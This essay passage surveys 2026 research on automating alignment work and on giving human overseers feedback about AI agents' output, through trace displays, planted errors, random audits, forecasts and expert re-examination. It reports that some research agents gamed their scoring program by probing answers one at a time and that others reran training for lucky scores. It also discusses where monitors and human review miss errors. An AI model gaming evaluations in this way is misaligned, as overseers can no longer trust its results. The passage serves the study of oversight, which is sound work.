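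Much alignment research is normal science, and its experiments can run faster than those in biology because they are done on AI models. Carlsmith therefore expects that people can evaluate automated experimental research about as well as they evaluate other sciences. Thousands of AIs could then study evaluation methods, including which forms of debate lead ignorant judges to the truth, how behavior carries over from easy tasks to harder ones, and how to infer a model's motives from its internal workings. Better methods would make it safer to automate conceptual research.

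The plan can start with AI agents that match the best human experts rather than superintelligent researchers, and people already evaluate expert-level research. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to solve the same evaluation problems in medicine, engineering and business, so alignment researchers wouldn't have to solve them alone.

This reverses the argument in the five premises, because automation would keep adding to the work people can check instead of leaving them with only the work they can't. Some conceptual work might even become directly testable. Researchers could ask an AI system to forecast events that occurred after its training data end, or to predict what will happen in a simulated society and then run the simulation.

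Carlsmith acknowledges that experts already disagree about which alignment research is good, and that people can often trust a human colleague to be trying to do good work but have less evidence of this for an AI system. Any case that a system is safe is also partly conceptual, because someone has to combine the experimental results into an estimate of the risk. The plan could make that judgment much better informed, but it can't replace it with an experiment, for the reason Griffin gives.

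### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic has begun to test the first part of this plan. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weak model stands in for people and the strong one for an AI system that surpasses them. Each method is scored by the share of the performance gap it closes, from 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor to 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers.

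Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97% of it in five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on math and coding problems, while a second worked on math but not code. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top methods on a full-scale Anthropic model, the gain was only half a point, which could be chance. They suspect they hadn't adapted it well enough.

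The agents could improve so quickly because a separate program held the correct answers and scored every submission. Some agents exploited this program by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. The researchers had not predicted how the agents would cheat. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

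*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended this work to ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train each out of a small model without making it less capable. For all ten, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven problems for which human researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. However, the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

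A monitor flagged only 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating, and in two-thirds of those the agent had just rerun the same training, hoping for a lucky score. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

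Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because benchmarks for them already existed. They cite Bowkis and colleagues to argue that such work is comparatively safe to automate, because a benchmark, not a fallible person, determines whether a fix works. AI can contribute to alignment before people can judge fuzzy research, since a large amount of useful work evidently doesn't need that judgment.

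In the study by Chen and colleagues, people still decided what would count as deception and whether each benchmark measured it. To do this, they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses per benchmark. AI graders scored some of the benchmarks, and a single AI model both conducted and graded the main audits, so a blind spot in that model could affect every result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to improve when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. They also warn that some failures may appear only over days of work by an agent. Each attempt to fix one would then take far longer than the 30 minutes of training their agents used, and alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities.

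## Ways to give overseers feedback where the work gives none

Unlike Anthropic's automated researchers, people who oversee software designs or research plans rarely have a program to score their work, but their employers can create some feedback for them. A more common remedy is to show overseers more clearly what an AI agent did, and several experiments in 2026 tested how much that helps.

### Clearer displays of an agent's work

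AI agents usually leave a trace, a record of their steps and stated reasons that can be too long to read closely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, of how people check the traces of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web to answer questions and run errands.

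With the standard display, which lists every step along with summaries, people missed small errors that changed the result. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it guessed, and only three of the six people using it noticed.

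The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. People recognized only 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, which may explain part of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart draws attention to the process.

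The last study compared the standard display with a new one that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. The reported averages imply these counts:

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
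| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught errors faster with the new display but didn't catch more of them. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the standard display. Confidence rose most when people were wrong. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real gain in accuracy, and the time saved could be due to chance.

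Two other experiments did find that a new display improved accuracy. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people multiple-choice questions about coding agents' traces. Accuracy rose from 76% with ordinary logs to 95% with a visual display, and the average time per question fell from 100 seconds to 44. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) found a rise from 80% to 93% in a study of eight people, although some of the rise is due to one person who scored 50% with the older display.

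In both experiments, people answered questions about what an agent had done, such as where a run went wrong, and could find the answers in the trace. They didn't have to decide whether a plausible result was correct when nothing pointed to a problem. Better displays evidently help people answer a question they already know to ask, but people using them still don't learn whether their verdicts were right, so they can't find out if they have become more confident for no good reason.

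### Measuring overseers and training them

Feedback can measure overseers, by showing how often their judgments are right, or train them, by improving their later judgments. A secret test whose results go only to a manager measures reviewers but teaches them nothing. There are at least five ways to create feedback:

| Method | What it reveals | Main cost | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cases | Whether reviewers catch known errors | Making convincing errors | Measures reviewers, and can train them if they see their results |
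| Random share of a machine's cases | How often the machine is wrong | Time spent on mostly correct work | Measures the machine and gives people practice |
| Scored forecasts | Whether confidence matches outcomes | Waiting for the outcomes | Measures and trains, slowly |
| Finished projects | Whether judges can foresee real results | Preparing old records | Measures and trains |
| Expensive re-examination | Whether ordinary judgments hold up | Expert time | Measures reviewers, and can train them if they see the findings |

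### Planted cases

Some industries already test people with cases whose answers someone else knows. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Transportation Security Administration adds images of fictitious weapons to the X-rays that airport screeners are viewing. Clinical laboratories in the US must process test samples alongside real patients' samples.

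Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to plant flaws in their agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden security hole. The companies would then report what share got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Their employer, Apollo Research, has already tested AI monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers. They also suggest planting flawed proposals for major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, to see how often people overrule them.

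In one such test, reported in *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. A manager who knew this would not treat a reviewer's approval as strong evidence that the work was sound.

Planted cases are less promising as a way to make people better at finding errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested them against double reading, in which two people search each image and a third settles disagreements. In the protocol with planted cases, only one person searched each image at first, and other people reviewed anything that person reported. The searchers spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target, and got feedback on those images. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44% without adding to the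 searchers' workload.

With the planted targets, people found more real targets but also raised more false alarms. In the more realistic of two experiments, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and people were no better at telling targets from non-targets than under double reading. Chen and Howe therefore advise against a clinical trial. Their participants were mostly students searching simulated images, so radiologists might respond differently. The planted targets also replaced a second reader, so the experiments don't show what would happen if a clinic added them and kept both readers.

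A much larger study suggests why false alarms rose. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, collected over 300,000 judgments from 803 people who classified photographs of skin as cancer or harmless moles. People were more likely to answer "cancer" in the next set after a set with feedback in which half the images showed cancer, and less likely after one in which only a fifth did. Their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed, and sets without feedback had little effect on the next set.

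People learn how suspicious to be from the share of planted cases that contain problems. An organization might want reviewers to be more suspicious if missing a security hole would be far worse than investigating a false alarm. But it has to count false alarms as well as catches, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

One experiment with programmers suggests that seeing results may do more than this. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had 36 people use a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a defect the visible checks didn't detect. People fixed 10 of 36 defects (28%) in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had performed, they fixed 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. Everyone saw their results, so the improvement could have come from practice alone. Their confidence was no better calibrated afterward. Across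 both rounds, people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect.

Increased vigilance may also fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in task difficulty, but these numbers are small.

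The main weakness of planted errors is that somebody had to know how to make them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was far too easy, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. The best system caught 71 errors, and the seven that every system missed were all deletions. Litvak doesn't know whether the errors resemble those in real papers, or how common each kind is.

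The mix of errors in a test can change a score substantially. Reviewers who catch 90% of conspicuous mistakes and 10% of subtle ones, as in the earlier example, would catch half the errors in a test with equal numbers of each. In real work where nine in ten errors were subtle, they would catch only 18%. Pistillo and colleagues add that people behave differently when they suspect a test, which probably makes scores too high. Missing planted errors is therefore good evidence that a reviewer is weak, but catching them is much weaker evidence that the reviewer would find mistakes nobody has thought of.

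### A random share of the machine's cases

An organization can still send people some of the easy cases that a machine settles. It has to choose those cases at random to learn how often the machine is wrong. Suppose a machine settles 100,000 cases. It gets 11% wrong of the 10,000 in which it has low confidence and 1% wrong of the other 90,000, so its overall error rate is 2%. People who saw only the low-confidence cases would estimate 11% and would never see the 900 errors the machine made with high confidence.

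The number of random cases needed to estimate an error rate is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

where p is the error rate, E is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For an error rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point, n is about 753, and about 15 of those cases would contain an error. A margin of half a point would take about 3,000 cases. The answer barely depends on how many cases the machine handles, so audits become relatively cheaper as its workload grows. An organization can also check low-confidence cases more heavily, provided it chooses at random within each group and weights the results by the size of the groups.

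People need far larger samples to detect rare, disastrous errors. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases, they would have to check about 30,000 cases. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at Anthropic review about 50 records of agents' activity per week, out of roughly 100,000 that AI monitors flag. If they reviewed random records at that rate, a sample of 753 would take 15 weeks and a sample of 30,000 would take more than 11 years. Because they review only records that the monitors flagged, they can't learn from these reviews how much the monitors miss.

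The formula also assumes that people recognize errors. Suppose reviewers performed like the experts in *EduPanel*, catching 44% of errors and objecting to 10% of correct work. If the machine's true error rate were 2%, they would object to 10.7% of its cases, and over nine in ten of those objections would be mistaken. An organization that knew exactly how often its reviewers made each kind of mistake could correct for this, but it would need about 32,000 cases instead of 753. Random audits therefore suit checkable work much better than work that people judge poorly.

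Later events can expose some of the errors that reviewers miss. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track defects in random samples of AI-generated work, including how severe each defect is and how long it took to discover. Over time, this would show which kinds of error get past review, except those that are never discovered.

Random cases also keep people in practice, much as the rules for pilots and reactor operators are meant to. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who lost the 800 easy ones learned the outcome of only 20 judgments. Getting back a random tenth of the easy cases would add 72 known outcomes. These could show that the reviewer had stopped paying attention, but they would be of little help in assessing the reviewer's judgment of the hard cases.

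### Scored forecasts

Although there is no set date for judging whether a software design was good, a reviewer can estimate the probability that another team will have to rewrite a component within a year, and someone can check the result when the year is over. A well-calibrated reviewer who makes 50 forecasts with 90% confidence would be right 40 times or fewer only about 2.5% of the time if the outcomes are independent, so a score that low would be good evidence of overconfidence.

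Recording a probability takes seconds, so the main drawback is the wait to learn the outcome. Reviewers can shorten the wait by predicting events in the next month, such as whether an experiment will give the same result when a colleague reruns it. Someone other than the reviewer should judge the outcome, using criteria fixed in advance.

Reviewers can also change the outcomes they forecast. If a reviewer predicts that a design will fail and the engineers then fix it, the forecast looks wrong even though the warning was right. Reviewers should therefore forecast what will happen if the work goes ahead unchanged. If they reject the work, nobody can check that forecast unless the organization lets a few rejected projects, chosen at random, go ahead. This is reasonable only where failure does little harm.

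Forecasting gives overseers feedback on real cases, but on a substitute for the question that matters. A component may survive for a year because it is well designed or because people are afraid to change it. Someone who forecasts one-year results well may still judge ten-year results poorly. Practice at forecasting can probably reduce overconfidence somewhat, as feedback did in some of the laboratory experiments, but those experiments give less reason to expect more accurate judgments.

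### Finished projects

Old projects can give overseers feedback in an afternoon that would otherwise take years. An engineer could review a ten-year-old design using only the documents available at the time, estimate the chance that it would cause serious trouble, and then learn what happened. Forty such cases would show the engineer more long-term outcomes than many people see in a career. Bowkis and colleagues rely on the same idea when they suggest testing oversight methods on completed research projects.

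Unlike a planted error, a mistake in an old project may be one that every reviewer missed at the time. The later result exposed it, so nobody had to know in advance how to recognize it. Old projects often also come with an account of what went wrong, which can show judges which part of their reasoning was mistaken, not just whether they were right.

Organizers must make sure that judges can't recognize the project and remove later documents that could give away the result. Outcomes depend partly on luck, so one failure doesn't prove that a design was bad. If the organizers pick famous disasters, half the practice projects might fail when only a tenth of current ones do. Wolfe's results suggest that this would make people too ready to predict failure, so organizers should draw projects at random from a complete list.

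A more serious problem is that the mistakes in most old projects are human ones. Practice on these projects could therefore make overseers better at judging designs without preparing them for the errors an AI system makes. Organizations can add AI-written projects once their results are known, but when results are slow to appear this will take years, and by then newer systems may fail in different ways.

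### Expensive re-examination

An organization can also take a random sample of its reviewers' routine judgments and have experts examine the same work far more thoroughly. Suppose reviewers spend one hour on each of 10,000 changes, and a thorough examination takes 40 hours. Re-examining 100 changes would take 4,000 hours, adding 40% to the total review time. If 80 of the 100 judgments held up, the reviewers' estimated accuracy would be 80%, give or take eight percentage points. That is precise enough to show whether reviewers are performing very poorly, but a sample of 100 would contain only about two examples of an error that occurs 2% of the time.

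The experts shouldn't know the original verdict, since it could influence theirs. They should also use a different method where they can, such as repeating an experiment instead of rereading the report. If the reviewers and experts share a mistaken theory, spending longer on the same kind of reading will probably leave both equally wrong.

This method uses real work with its natural mix of errors, which ordinary records capture poorly. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports that the human on a team caught 12%, 12% and 26% of certain AI agents' errors in three experiments, none of them planted errors. However, these percentages include only errors that someone eventually noticed, and the agents may have corrected some before the human had a chance to. A thorough re-examination could find errors that the whole team missed.

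Re-examination can also test the cheaper methods. An organization could compare reviewers' scores on planted errors or finished projects with how often re-examination confirms their ordinary judgments. If the reviewers who did best on planted errors did no better on real work, planted-error scores would be a poor guide to which reviewers to trust. With 100 re-examined judgments from each reviewer, the organization could usually tell a reviewer who is 90% accurate from one who is 70% accurate, but not one who is 85% accurate from one who is 80% accurate.
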